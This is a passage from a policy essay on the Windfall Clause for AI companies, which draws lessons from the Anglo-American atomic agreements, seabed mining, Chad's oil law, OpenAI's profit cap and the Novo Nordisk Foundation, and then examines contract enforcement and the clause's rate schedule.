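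He cared much more about the weapon. He warned Bush that Germany or Russia might win the race and use the bomb for blackmail, according to OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. His science adviser, Lord Cherwell, told the Americans that Britain mainly wanted the bomb to restrain the Soviet Union after the war. In September 1944 both Cherwell and Bush told Roosevelt that they expected no important industrial use of atomic energy for perhaps ten years.

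Churchill also thought he had no better option. In May 1944 he wrote to Cherwell that he was "absolutely sure we cannot get any better terms by ourselves". He accepted that people might later judge him "too confiding", but he had "no fear" that the Americans would "maltreat us or cheat us".

In return for his concession, the exchange of information resumed, and British scientists went to work at Los Alamos. One of them, William Penney, later led the design of Britain's own bomb. Even if the United States stopped sending information after the war, Britain would keep what Penney and his colleagues had learned.

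### A stronger promise that the Americans could not find

In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Churchill and Roosevelt committed to collaborating in peacetime, which the Quebec Agreement had not done. Under their memorandum, enclosed with Churchill's letter *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, "full collaboration" for both military and commercial purposes was to continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On this wording, neither government could end the collaboration alone.

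The promise was still a private understanding between two men. A few days later, Roosevelt told Bush that he favoured complete exchange with Britain after the war. Bush and his colleague James Conant had just written to Stimson about the need for a treaty with Britain. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) explains that he did not mention this to the President because Cherwell was in the room. Roosevelt therefore missed a chance to hear why his promise needed a firmer legal basis.

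The next day, in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944), Bush wrote that he thought Roosevelt had signed the Quebec Agreement without full advice on its post-war clauses, and he worried that Roosevelt was making the same mistake again. Two days later, according to a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944), Stimson told Bush how hard it was to hold the President's attention long enough to discuss the matter properly.

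When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the Hyde Park memorandum and had to rely on Britain for a record of what the United States had promised it. Stimson asked the British for a copy, and Churchill sent a photograph of the document with a trusted officer.

### "Full and effective" cooperation

When the war ended, the Americans told the British that the sharing of information must stop until the governments made new arrangements. Attlee went to Washington in November 1945 to make them. By then Harry Truman was president.

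On 15 November Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, issued a public declaration (Truman Library, 1945). They offered to share basic science with any country that would do the same. They would hold back details of industrial uses until there were enforceable safeguards, because the same methods could help a country build a bomb.

The next day the three men signed a short private memorandum. Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, included its text in his history, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The three men wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" among their countries, and asked the Combined Policy Committee to recommend how to arrange it. The memorandum did not specify whether this cooperation included the industrial details they had declined to give the rest of the world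 the day before.

General Groves and Sir John Anderson, who advised Attlee on atomic energy, prepared a more detailed paper for the committee. It proposed full cooperation in basic research, but left cooperation on plants to whatever arrangements the committee considered mutually beneficial. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* from that December, the American Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, said the new document would replace the whole Quebec Agreement, including the fourth clause.

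The committee also worked on letters in which the President would finally specify terms under that clause, agreeing that Britain should face no restrictions on developing atomic energy for industry. This would have settled one legal question in Britain's favour, but the permission would have been of limited use because Britain needed help designing reactors.

Article 102 of the United Nations Charter then created a problem for the plan. It requires members to register their international agreements, and the Americans feared that publishing this one would damage the coming talks on international control. Meanwhile, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. The committee deadlocked on 15 April 1946.

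Attlee wrote to Truman the following day, arguing that "full and effective" cooperation had to mean at least full exchange of information and a fair division of materials. Truman replied on 20 April that the words were very general, and that nobody had told him they would oblige the United States to help build a British plant. If anyone had, he wrote, "I would not have signed the memorandum". Truman quotes the exchange at length in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs.

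Canada did not want to choose, so its embassy replied that Canada had given the Americans full information about its work, and left them to draw their own conclusions. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, called this "a method of escaping from the predicament of undertaking any interpretation at all".

Each side had a reasonable case. Truman was right that the Quebec Agreement provided for exchanging information about plants only as far as the wartime project needed it, and the paper by Groves and Anderson supports his narrow reading. The Hyde Park memorandum supports Attlee, since it is hard to collaborate fully on commercial and military development while keeping the plants secret. The part of his reply that Truman quotes discusses Quebec and the November memorandum but leaves out Hyde Park.

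Attlee tried again in June with a long account of Britain's contribution. Truman held back his answer because Congress was considering Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill. On 1 August Truman signed the bill as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act barred sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country, including Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

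### Why the promise failed

Vague wording made the promise easier to escape. Truman and Attlee read the same four words differently, and a committee with no independent member could not decide between the two readings. But the Hyde Park memorandum was fairly clear that collaboration should continue after the war, and the collaboration still ended.

Kimball reports that Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, so it passed the act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. Churchill later said that McMahon had told him the act would not have passed if Congress had known. This claim suited Churchill, and other evidence points against it. When Senator Arthur Vandenberg learned in 1947 that Britain could veto American use of the bomb, he was appalled and wanted to end the arrangement. Truman knew about the agreement when he signed the act and could have told congressional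 leaders in confidence, so secrecy alone does not explain what happened.

A related weakness was that the promise had only presidents' signatures behind it, not a statute. Roosevelt could direct his officials during the war, but he could not stop a later Congress from forbidding what he had promised. The evidence that this mattered is strong for the period after 1946. Even when the two governments agreed to resume some exchange, Arneson identifies the 1946 act as the obstacle to going further. The act cannot explain the original stoppage, because American officials had cut off information a year before it passed.

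The change of leaders also mattered, because Attlee, unlike Churchill, could not appeal to the president who had made the promise. Truman had not taken part in the earlier conversations, and the State Department's *Editorial note* on the 1944 Quebec conference explains that Roosevelt did not usually keep records of his private talks with Churchill. Still, American officials had resisted sharing while Roosevelt was alive. By Kimball's count, Roosevelt had to agree to it three times before the dispute died down.

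Security fears explain why the Americans were more willing to discuss research than plants. Arneson records that they worried about having plutonium reactors in a country as vulnerable to attack as Britain. Early in 1946 the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which involved a British physicist, gave them another reason for caution. But fear of spies and a wish to keep a monopoly lead to the same policy, so the documents cannot fully show how much each mattered. Roitto (2015), a dissertation on British atomic policy, concludes that the Americans seem to have used their refusal as a way to strengthen their own position after the war.

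Of these causes, the lack of a statute did the most lasting damage. But the Americans probably refused at first because by late 1945 they had working plants and needed little from British scientists, although they still needed uranium.

### What brought the Americans back

The two countries bought uranium together, most of it from the Congo. In July 1945 they agreed that all of it should go to the United States while the war lasted. British officials pointed out that this left their country without a reserve, according to the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*.

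A year later Britain obtained half of the new ore. Its own reactors were not ready, so uranium piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the Americans decided to reopen talks after consulting the responsible committee of Congress. The aims Arneson lists include acquiring the British stockpile, securing more of the Congo's ore and winning British help in negotiations with South Africa, but not honouring the wartime promises.

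The result was a January 1948 arrangement known as the *modus vivendi*. The United States consistently received most of the ore available under it. The two countries and Canada agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. Britain gave up the Quebec Agreement, including its veto over the bomb and the fourth clause, under which no president had specified any terms.

Britain therefore got some information in exchange for uranium, but not a return to the wartime partnership. Talks about closer cooperation collapsed in 1950 after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked in the British team at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

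Britain went on without American help. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952, opened the Calder Hall power station in 1956 and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Congress had by then relaxed the rules on sharing civil information, and the two countries signed an agreement on civil uses in 1955. On 2 July 1958 an amendment to the American atomic energy law took effect, letting the United States exchange much more information about nuclear weapons with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing them. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Under it Britain bought an American reactor for its first nuclear submarine.

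Britain thus got most of the military help it had wanted in 1946 after showing that it could manage alone. By 1958 it had more bargaining power, because it could offer designs and test results in return and an American refusal would no longer have kept it from having the bomb. The Soviet Union's first bomb test in 1949 had also made American secrecy less valuable, and its launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 had made Washington keener to pool work with its allies. It is therefore hard to know how far British weapons alone would have moved Congress.

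This is discouraging for most possible beneficiaries of a Windfall Clause. They will have no uranium to withhold or rival technology to trade, so they would depend much more than Britain did on the promise's wording and on someone with the power to enforce it.

### Rewriting the fourth clause

A better version of the clause might have read as follows. The figures are only illustrations.

> (a) This clause takes effect in the first year that the United States government and American firms together sell more than $10 million of atomic power, reactors, nuclear fuel and isotopes. (b) For thirty years from then, the United States shall pay Britain 1% of the revenue from these sales. It shall also give Britain the designs and operating records of every civil reactor that American firms offer for export. (c) Either government may take a dispute about this clause to three arbitrators. Each government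 shall appoint one, and those two shall draw the third by lot from a list of neutral judges attached to this agreement. A majority decision binds both governments. (d) The President shall show this clause to the leaders of both houses of Congress in confidence within ninety days. He shall ask Congress to enact it within ninety days of the first public announcement of the project.

The payment could have been large. By Turchetti's figure, foreign purchases came to at least $20 billion in the decade after 1953. Those purchases alone would have brought Britain $200 million, a tenth of what the Manhattan Project cost.

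This wording would have prevented the argument over what was "fair and just", because officials could have calculated the payment from sales figures. A new president would not have needed to know what Roosevelt had meant. The third arbitrator could have broken a tie, which the Combined Policy Committee could not do. The confidential briefing was possible even in wartime, because the War Department told a few congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944 to get funding for it. Those leaders would at least have known about the promise when they voted on the 1946 act.

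Congress could still have refused to enact the clause, and without its approval the President could not have paid Britain from the Treasury. Congress could also have approved the clause and overridden it later, because American courts follow a statute when it conflicts with an earlier treaty. The arbitrators could then have declared the United States in breach, but they could not have collected the money.

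The new clause would have done even less to ease security fears. A civil reactor's design can help a country make plutonium, so Congress would probably have blocked the second half of paragraph (b). It would have been less likely to block the payment of 1% of sales, because the 1946 act restricted information and a payment would not reveal how to build a bomb.

The rewrite would not have settled the quarrel between Attlee and Truman either. Attlee wanted help with plutonium plants in 1946, years before anyone had commercial sales to share. To get that help, Britain needed a fifth clause with a start date for exchanging information about plants and a rule for what would happen after the war.

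Churchill might have failed to get any of this. A demand for 1% would have confirmed the American suspicion that Britain was after money, and he could have lost the wartime exchange, which he valued more. On the other hand, Bush and Cherwell thought industrial use was about ten years away, so Roosevelt might have considered 1% a small concession. Churchill never tested this, because he offered to leave the terms to Roosevelt.

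## Making the promise hold when the money arrives

The Windfall Clause costs a firm far more to keep than to sign. In the example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a promise that costs a firm about $650 million at signing becomes a debt of $488 billion a year if the windfall comes. Skipping just the first payment would save the firm about 750 times what the promise seemed to cost.

By then the firm would also find it easier to skip the payment. It would have gained the goodwill from signing long ago, the directors who signed would probably have left, and it could outspend almost anyone in court or in politics. Economists use the term time inconsistency for plans that suit people when they make them but not when they have to carry them out. Britain faced a version of this problem after the Quebec Agreement, once the Americans had working plants and little further need of British scientists.

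Of the four promises made about future gains from deep-sea mining, Chad's oil, OpenAI and Danish insulin, only the Danish one has held.

### The seabed as common heritage

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly to treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Potato-sized lumps on the floor of the Pacific contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, and many people at the time expected companies to start collecting them soon. The General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970, and the United States voted for it.

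The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention turned the principle into detailed rules. To mine the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, a company would need a contract from a new International Seabed Authority. The company could choose to pay the Authority 5% of the value of its metals for the first ten years of production and 12% after that. An applicant also had to identify two sites of similar value, so that the Authority could keep one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment and know-how on the open market, the applicant had to supply its own technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms".

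The Reagan administration refused to sign, partly because of this compulsory technology transfer. Britain and West Germany stayed out too. These countries were home to many of the firms that could have mined the seabed, so the promise mostly bound states that had nothing to share.

By 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force, but nearly all of them were developing countries. They agreed to renegotiate because they would otherwise have to run an expensive Authority without the rich countries' money or miners. An agreement in 1994 cancelled the compulsory technology transfer and left the Enterprise to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. It also replaced the fixed percentages with payments to be set by the Authority, which had to be fair to both sides and similar to those for mining on land. In 2025 the Authority's members were still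 arguing about the rates.

Metal prices had fallen by 1994 and nobody was close to mining, so the developing countries gave up little they could have used at the time. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved the convention.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law for mining in international waters. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary. It already held exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, in areas the convention reserves for developing countries. The Authority objected that no state may license mining there on its own. The United States maintains that a country outside the convention does not have to follow its mining rules.

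The 1980 law originally came with a tax of 0.75% of the metals' value, which would have gone into a fund for sharing revenue internationally. The tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined anything. Trump's order asked officials only to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible.

Developing countries have had some return from the convention, including training for their scientists and the reserved sites. But by 2025 there had been no commercial mining, so there was no revenue to share. The case is unusual because countries weakened the promise before any money arrived. The countries with the technology could stay outside the convention, and the others weakened its terms to bring them in. A Windfall Clause would face the same pressure if the leading AI company refused to sign and everyone else badly wanted it to.

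### Chad's oil revenue law

Chad had oil in the 1990s but no coast, so it needed a pipeline through Cameroon, part of a project costing about $4 billion. The oil companies wanted the World Bank involved, mainly because its presence would make the governments less likely to seize the project or change the terms. The Bank wanted some assurance that the money would reach the poor. Chad's parliament therefore passed an oil revenue law, which President Idriss Déby signed in January 1999, more than four years before any oil flowed.

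The law set clear rules for the oil money. Royalties and dividends from the first three oilfields went into an account in London. The law set aside 10% for a savings fund for future generations. Of the rest, 80% was for health, education, rural development and similar purposes, 5% for the region that produced the oil, and 15% for the government's general budget. A committee that included members from outside the government had to approve the spending.

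Oil began to flow in 2003, and the price rose far above what the planners had assumed. In January 2006 Déby signed amendments that abolished the savings fund, doubled the general budget's share to 30% and added security to the list of priorities. He was facing an armed rebellion, which reached the capital that April, so his claim to need the money for defence had some basis.

The World Bank suspended its loans, which froze the London account and put real pressure on the government for a few months. Déby threatened to shut off the oil in response. In July the two sides reached a settlement in which Chad promised to spend 70% of its budget on reducing poverty but did not bring back the savings fund. In September 2008, after the Bank concluded that Chad was not keeping this promise either, the government repaid about $66 million of loans early and the Bank withdrew from the project.

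By then Chad earned well over $1 billion a year from oil, so buying its way out cost it a few weeks' revenue. The Bank's power came from being a lender, and the oil boom meant Chad no longer needed one. Chadians got some roads and schools from the oil money, but they lost the savings fund and outside control of the spending.

The London account is the part worth copying. The oil companies paid into it directly, so Chad had to ask for money that someone else was holding, and for a time the Bank could block its release. A Windfall Clause that leaves all the money with the company until the payment date gives the distributor no such control.

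### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, it announced a cap on investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the cap as a precedent for the Windfall Clause.

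Outsiders soon found the cap hard to follow. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, explains that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". In 2023 OpenAI loosened the cap so that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would increase it about tenfold in thirteen years.

In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares in the company instead. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

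OpenAI said it needed a structure that would let it raise capital and attract staff, and that ordinary shares would tie the foundation's resources to the company's growth. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, added in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Investors also pressed for the change. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reported that SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not converted. Fortune (2025) noted that the deal also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital.

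Whether the public gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that investors' and employees' caps add up to $1 trillion, and ignore the warrant and any later issue of shares:

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
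| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The shares are better for the nonprofit whenever OpenAI does merely very well, but the cap is better in the extreme futures that the Windfall Clause is meant for. The warrant would narrow that gap, but it would have to be enormous to close it.

One of the main objections to the change was that OpenAI would be handing investors profits it had promised to the public. A group of former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers made this argument in April 2025, when they asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, to stop an earlier plan under which the nonprofit would also have lost control of the company. In May OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. It made further changes after nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general, but it still removed the cap on investors'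 profits.

This is hard to call a breach of contract, because the nonprofit was the party entitled to the excess and its own board unanimously approved the exchange, with advice from independent financial advisers. But the arrangement was weak because the board that had to defend the charity's claim also controlled the company that wanted to be rid of it. After the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, though OpenAI said a second would step down from it within a year.

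The foundation is now very rich on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, puts its holdings at the end of 2025 at about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. It had started 2025 with about $14 million and gave away about $41 million that year. Spending has since picked up. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), says that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million in the eight months to December 2026.

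That is a lot of money for an organisation that had almost none two years earlier, but it is a small part of what the OpenAI Foundation now owns. The foundation has committed $25 billion in all, initially for health research and for protecting society from AI's risks. American tax law requires a private foundation to spend about 5% of its assets a year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation does not count as one.

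The episode supports an objection to the Windfall Clause that O'Keefe and colleagues took seriously, which is that investors will prefer a company that hasn't made such a promise. OpenAI gave up its cap before it had earned anything like a windfall, because it needed more capital than investors would provide on the old terms.

### The foundation that makes insulin

In 1922 August Krogh, a Danish physiologist and Nobel laureate, visited the University of Toronto, where researchers had just shown that insulin could treat diabetes. His wife, Marie Krogh, was a doctor who had diabetes. He returned with permission to make insulin in Scandinavia, and the next year he and the physician Hans Christian Hagedorn founded Nordisk Insulinlaboratorium. They set it up as an independent institution without private owners and used its surplus for research and the care of people with diabetes. Nordisk opened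 a diabetes hospital near Copenhagen in 1932.

Foundation ownership has held the business to a charitable purpose for a century. The patent licence from Toronto could not have done so, because a licence stops mattering when the patents expire. In 1989 Nordisk merged with its Danish rival Novo, which by then also belonged to a foundation, to form Novo Nordisk. The combined Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company through a holding company, but has about 77% of the votes. Its statutes bar it from selling the shares that give it this control, and its board cannot change its basic purpose without approval from the Danish authorities.

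The arrangement held when the money arrived. In the early 2020s, Novo Nordisk's drugs for diabetes and obesity made it, for a time, the most valuable company in Europe. Because the foundation already owned its share of the profits, it did not have to persuade the company to honour an old pledge, and it was soon giving away more than $1 billion a year. The foundation can also still use its votes. In late 2025, after a dispute with the foundation over who should sit on the board, the company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over.

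The Novo Nordisk example has limits. Ordinary investors own the other 72% of the company and receive that share of its dividends. The foundation's ownership also did not keep insulin cheap. Novo Nordisk charged high list prices in the United States for years, and announced cuts of up to 75% only in 2023. The company started small and grew for decades, so unlike an AI company, it never had to raise tens of billions of dollars from outsiders before it made a profit. It is also a single case, and a biased one, because people remember it only because it survived.

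Foundation ownership is at least a familiar legal form. O'Keefe and colleagues list it among their precedents, though they note that the law does not generally require such foundations to serve charitable ends.

| Promise | Who promised | Who could enforce it | What changed | What people received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | States that joined the 1982 convention | The Seabed Authority, but only within the convention | Technology transfer and fixed payments went in 1994. The United States opened its own route in 2025 | Training and reserved sites, but no mining revenue by 2025 |
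| Chad's oil | The government of Chad | The World Bank, as a lender and through the London account | Chad loosened the law in 2006 and repaid the Bank in 2008 | Some roads and schools, but no savings fund |
| OpenAI's cap | OpenAI's for-profit arm | The nonprofit's board and two attorneys general | Shares replaced the cap in 2025 | Shares and rights worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, and $1 billion in approved grants during 2026 |
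| Nordisk's insulin | Krogh and Hagedorn | The foundation, as owner, under Danish supervision | A merger in 1989 that kept foundation control | A century of spending on research and diabetes care |

The three promises that shrank were all more precise than the fourth clause of the Quebec Agreement. Chad's law and the 1982 convention set exact percentages, and OpenAI's first cap was a single number. Good drafting did not help much when the people entitled to the money had to bargain with someone who could walk away, or when the payer's board could agree to new terms. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is in a better position because it does not have to collect money from a reluctant company.

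### Signing without breaching a duty to shareholders

A company could try to escape the Windfall Clause by arguing that its directors had no right to sign it. Directors must act in the corporation's interests, and a shareholder might ask a court to stop them giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues examined this question mainly under the law of Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated.

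Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, under which they mostly defer to directors who made a decision carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A charitable gift must also be "reasonable", and judges use the limit on tax deductions, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a rough guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed over whether a company's gift for a museum came to 7% of its net income or to more than 15%, and the court approved the settlement without deciding which figure was right.

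A true windfall payment might well exceed 10% of income. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the decision on what the directors knew when they signed, and they compare signing to granting stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options. When he exercised them in 2012 and 2013, they brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were a reasonable bet in 2005, even though nobody would have approved a salary of that size.

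The comparison with Zuckerberg's options works better for timing than for purpose. The options gave him a reason to make the company more valuable, whereas a Windfall Clause benefits shareholders through goodwill, which is harder to measure. The argument also weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, because the expected cost rises and a judge might well ask what shareholders were getting in return. Public benefit corporations, such as OpenAI's for-profit arm, have more freedom to adopt a clause because they must pursue their stated mission and consider interests beyond those of their shareholders.

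Once a company has signed, the distributor's legal position gets stronger with time. A shareholder normally has three years from the signing to sue, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite a Delaware case in which the court held that carrying out an old contract does not restart that period. Delaware judges are also reluctant to take away an innocent party's contractual rights. In 2012 shareholders of the energy company El Paso asked a court to interfere with its sale to Kinder Morgan. The judge thought the shareholders would probably prove that something had gone wrong, but refused because Kinder Morgan had not agreed to the terms they wanted to impose.

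A promise also has to be enforceable in court. Contracts usually need each side to give something, which lawyers call consideration, and a promise to make a gift lacks it. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, American courts can still enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and breaking it would be unjust. An influential summary of American contract law would not require proof of reliance for pledges to charity. California and New York are stricter, but O’Keefe and colleagues think setting up a distributor to receive the money would be enough there.

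English law is less helpful. John Bridge began a study of the Clause in seven countries and territories while he was a law student. His *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* explains that English judges describe promissory estoppel as "a shield, not a sword", so a charity could not use it to sue for a broken pledge. The distributor can easily fix this by giving the company something in return, such as publicity or one dollar, which makes the Clause an ordinary contract.

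### What a distributor could recover in court

In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, Bridge argues that under English law, even a successful lawsuit over the clause often would not lead the court to order anything worth having.

A court's usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. If the loss depends on something uncertain, the judge estimates the chances, but ignores any chance that amounts to "remote speculation". A judge can instead order the company to do what it promised, which is called specific performance. English judges have discretion over whether to order this, and usually don't when money would be an adequate substitute.

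The problem arises if the company breaks the contract before the windfall. Bridge gives an example adapted from a comment by Will Greenman. A large shareholder in a signatory privately thinks that one business unit has an 80% chance of producing a windfall soon, while everyone else is sceptical. He gets the company to sell the unit to a firm that never signed, in exchange for shares in that firm. The signatory passes those shares on to its own shareholders, who will still collect any windfall, but the company that owed the money no longer has the business that would earn it.

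To get anything back, the distributor would have to prove both the unit's value and the signatory's bad faith. To undo the sale, it would also have to prove that the buyer was complicit. A judge who hears that one part of a company is about to earn more than 1% of world output may not believe it. The company would hold the evidence, as the government did when Fermi's group tried to price their patent.

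O'Keefe and colleagues had thought a sale of this kind would be bad business. The sale price counts as profit, so the Clause applies to it. Suppose a unit will earn profits worth $3 trillion and the Clause takes two-thirds. If the company sells the unit for less than $3 trillion, its shareholders get less than the $1 trillion they would have had by keeping it. This argument holds if the price reflects the unit's real value, but in Greenman's version the price looks low because hardly anyone knows what the unit is worth, and the shareholders make up the difference later through their shares in the buyer. Bridge adds that some buyers, such as governments, might pay more than the unit is worth to the company because they are more willing to wait for a return.

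He also thinks a company would usually gain by refusing to pay and risking a lawsuit, which lawyers call efficient breach. If the distributor had a 95% chance of winning the full $488 billion payment in court, refusing to pay would still save the company about $24 billion on average, enough to cover a very large legal bill.

That calculation leaves out the company's reputation, interest on the debt and the reaction of governments, and Bridge acknowledges that he has not counted such things. His argument is also much stronger for a breach before the windfall than after it. He accepts that a court would be unlikely to doubt profits the company had already reported. The distributor could then calculate what it was owed from the accounts.

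O'Keefe responded to Bridge mostly by helping him look for solutions. He suggested a clause in which both sides agree that a windfall is not remote speculation, so that the company could not claim the opposite in court. Bridge likes the idea but expects that an English judge would more likely than not strike the clause out as a penalty, since it could make the company pay billions for a windfall that might never have come. Bridge also proposes that the parties name a panel of experts in advance to value any loss, though the company would want sceptics on it.

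Bridge stressed that he was a student and that an experienced barrister should check his conclusions, and he shelved the project in 2023. His reading of English law may also be too pessimistic a guide to Delaware law. *Merger Remedies Unbound* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025) describes how Delaware courts now respect merger contract terms that call for specific performance, and how a new provision of the state's corporate code permits penalties in those contracts. These rules cover mergers, so a distributor could not simply rely on them to enforce a Windfall Clause. But Delaware's legislature has shown that it can change the law of remedies when companies want their promises to be believable, and supporters of a Windfall Clause could ask it for a similar provision.

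### Giving the distributor shares

Several of these problems shrink if the distributor owns shares in the company. Bridge recommends this because English courts treat some shares as unique, so they are more willing to order a company to hand them over than to order it to pay money. O'Keefe and colleagues note that directors would then owe the distributor the same duties they owe other shareholders. The company could still attract investors by selling them new shares with a prior claim on the windfall, though this would leave less for the distributor.

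Shares would also defeat Greenman's trick, provided the distributor already held them when the signatory sold the unit. The signatory would hand out the buyer's shares in proportion to its shareholders' holdings, so the distributor would get its portion. A right to receive shares only after profits cross the threshold would not protect the distributor in the same way, because the signatory might never earn those profits.

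But shares are harder to obtain. A Delaware company may have to amend its charter to create a new class of stock, which gives shareholders a chance to vote the scheme down. A company that gives away shares today also bears a definite cost, whereas the Clause appeals to a board because it will probably cost the company nothing.

### A defendant richer than anyone else

All of this assumes that courts still work. O'Keefe and colleagues list ways a company with a windfall might avoid paying, from finding loopholes to bribing or threatening judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts in stable countries with wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation, but they do not claim that these measures would be enough.

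In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, AI safety researcher Leike argues that a company with $11 trillion in yearly profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the clause. That is a million times the $10 million somebody might spend on drafting it today, which would itself be an extravagant sum. Leike looked for lawsuits with such lopsided spending and found none. Even when McDonald's sued two campaigners in Britain in the 1990s, it spent less than a thousand times what they did.

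The figure of $10 trillion is too high, because a company would not spend more on escaping a debt than the debt itself. Under the formula and the forecast of world output in O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a profit of $11 trillion would create a debt of about $1.7 trillion. The company could still outspend the distributor's $10 million by about 170,000 to one. A reader of Leike's critique made a better objection, that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, and the outcome then depends on the judge and the evidence. The distributor would not be limited to the original $10 million either. In the American tobacco litigation of the 1990s, which Leike also discusses, the states' lawyers earned more than $8 billion in fees from a settlement of $206 billion. Good lawyers would readily pursue a claim on $1.7 trillion for a small percentage of it, but they could not close a loophole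 in the original text.

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter is some evidence that a court can hold a very rich defendant to an expensive contract. In 2022 Musk, then the richest person in the world, tried to back out of buying the company for $44 billion. Twitter asked a Delaware court for specific performance, and Musk completed the purchase before the trial. *Foreword* (2023), an introduction to an issue of a New York University law journal, cites a BBC interview in which he admitted that he went ahead only because a judge was about to make him.

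Musk's later dealings with Delaware are less encouraging. A judge there cancelled his pay award from Tesla in January 2024, and Tesla moved its legal home to Texas that June. Other companies threatened to leave, and in 2025 Delaware changed its law in favour of controlling shareholders. Its supreme court restored the pay award later that year. Moving its legal home would not release a company from a contract it had already signed. But a state that depends on companies' fees has a reason to please the largest of them, and a company with a true windfall would have far more influence over it than Tesla had.

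A distributor would therefore be safer if it did not need to sue. When it signs, the company could place shares with independent trustees in more than one country. The trustees would be instructed to release the shares to the distributor if profits cross the threshold, and to return them to the company if a fixed date passes first. A company that wanted to escape its commitment would have to go to court to get the shares back. It could still move valuable work into another firm, so the trustees would need a right to a matching share of any business that it sold or split off.

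## Setting the threshold, the base and the rate

Trustees who hold a company's shares until its profits cross a threshold need an exact rule for when to release the shares and how many to release. The rule must specify the threshold, the base (what the company measures, such as profit or revenue) and the rate the company owes on that base. O'Keefe and colleagues offered one set of numbers as a "proof of concept" for others to improve on.

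### The illustrative windfall function

The function splits a company's yearly pre-tax profit into bands set relative to that year's gross world product. The dollar figures are based on the International Monetary Fund's estimate of about $117 trillion for 2025.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate owed on profit in the band | The band in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | Up to $117 billion |
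| 0.1–1% | 1% | $117 billion to $1.17 trillion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $1.17 trillion to $11.7 trillion |
| 10–100% | 50% | Above $11.7 trillion |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes:

- nothing on the first $268 billion
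- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion

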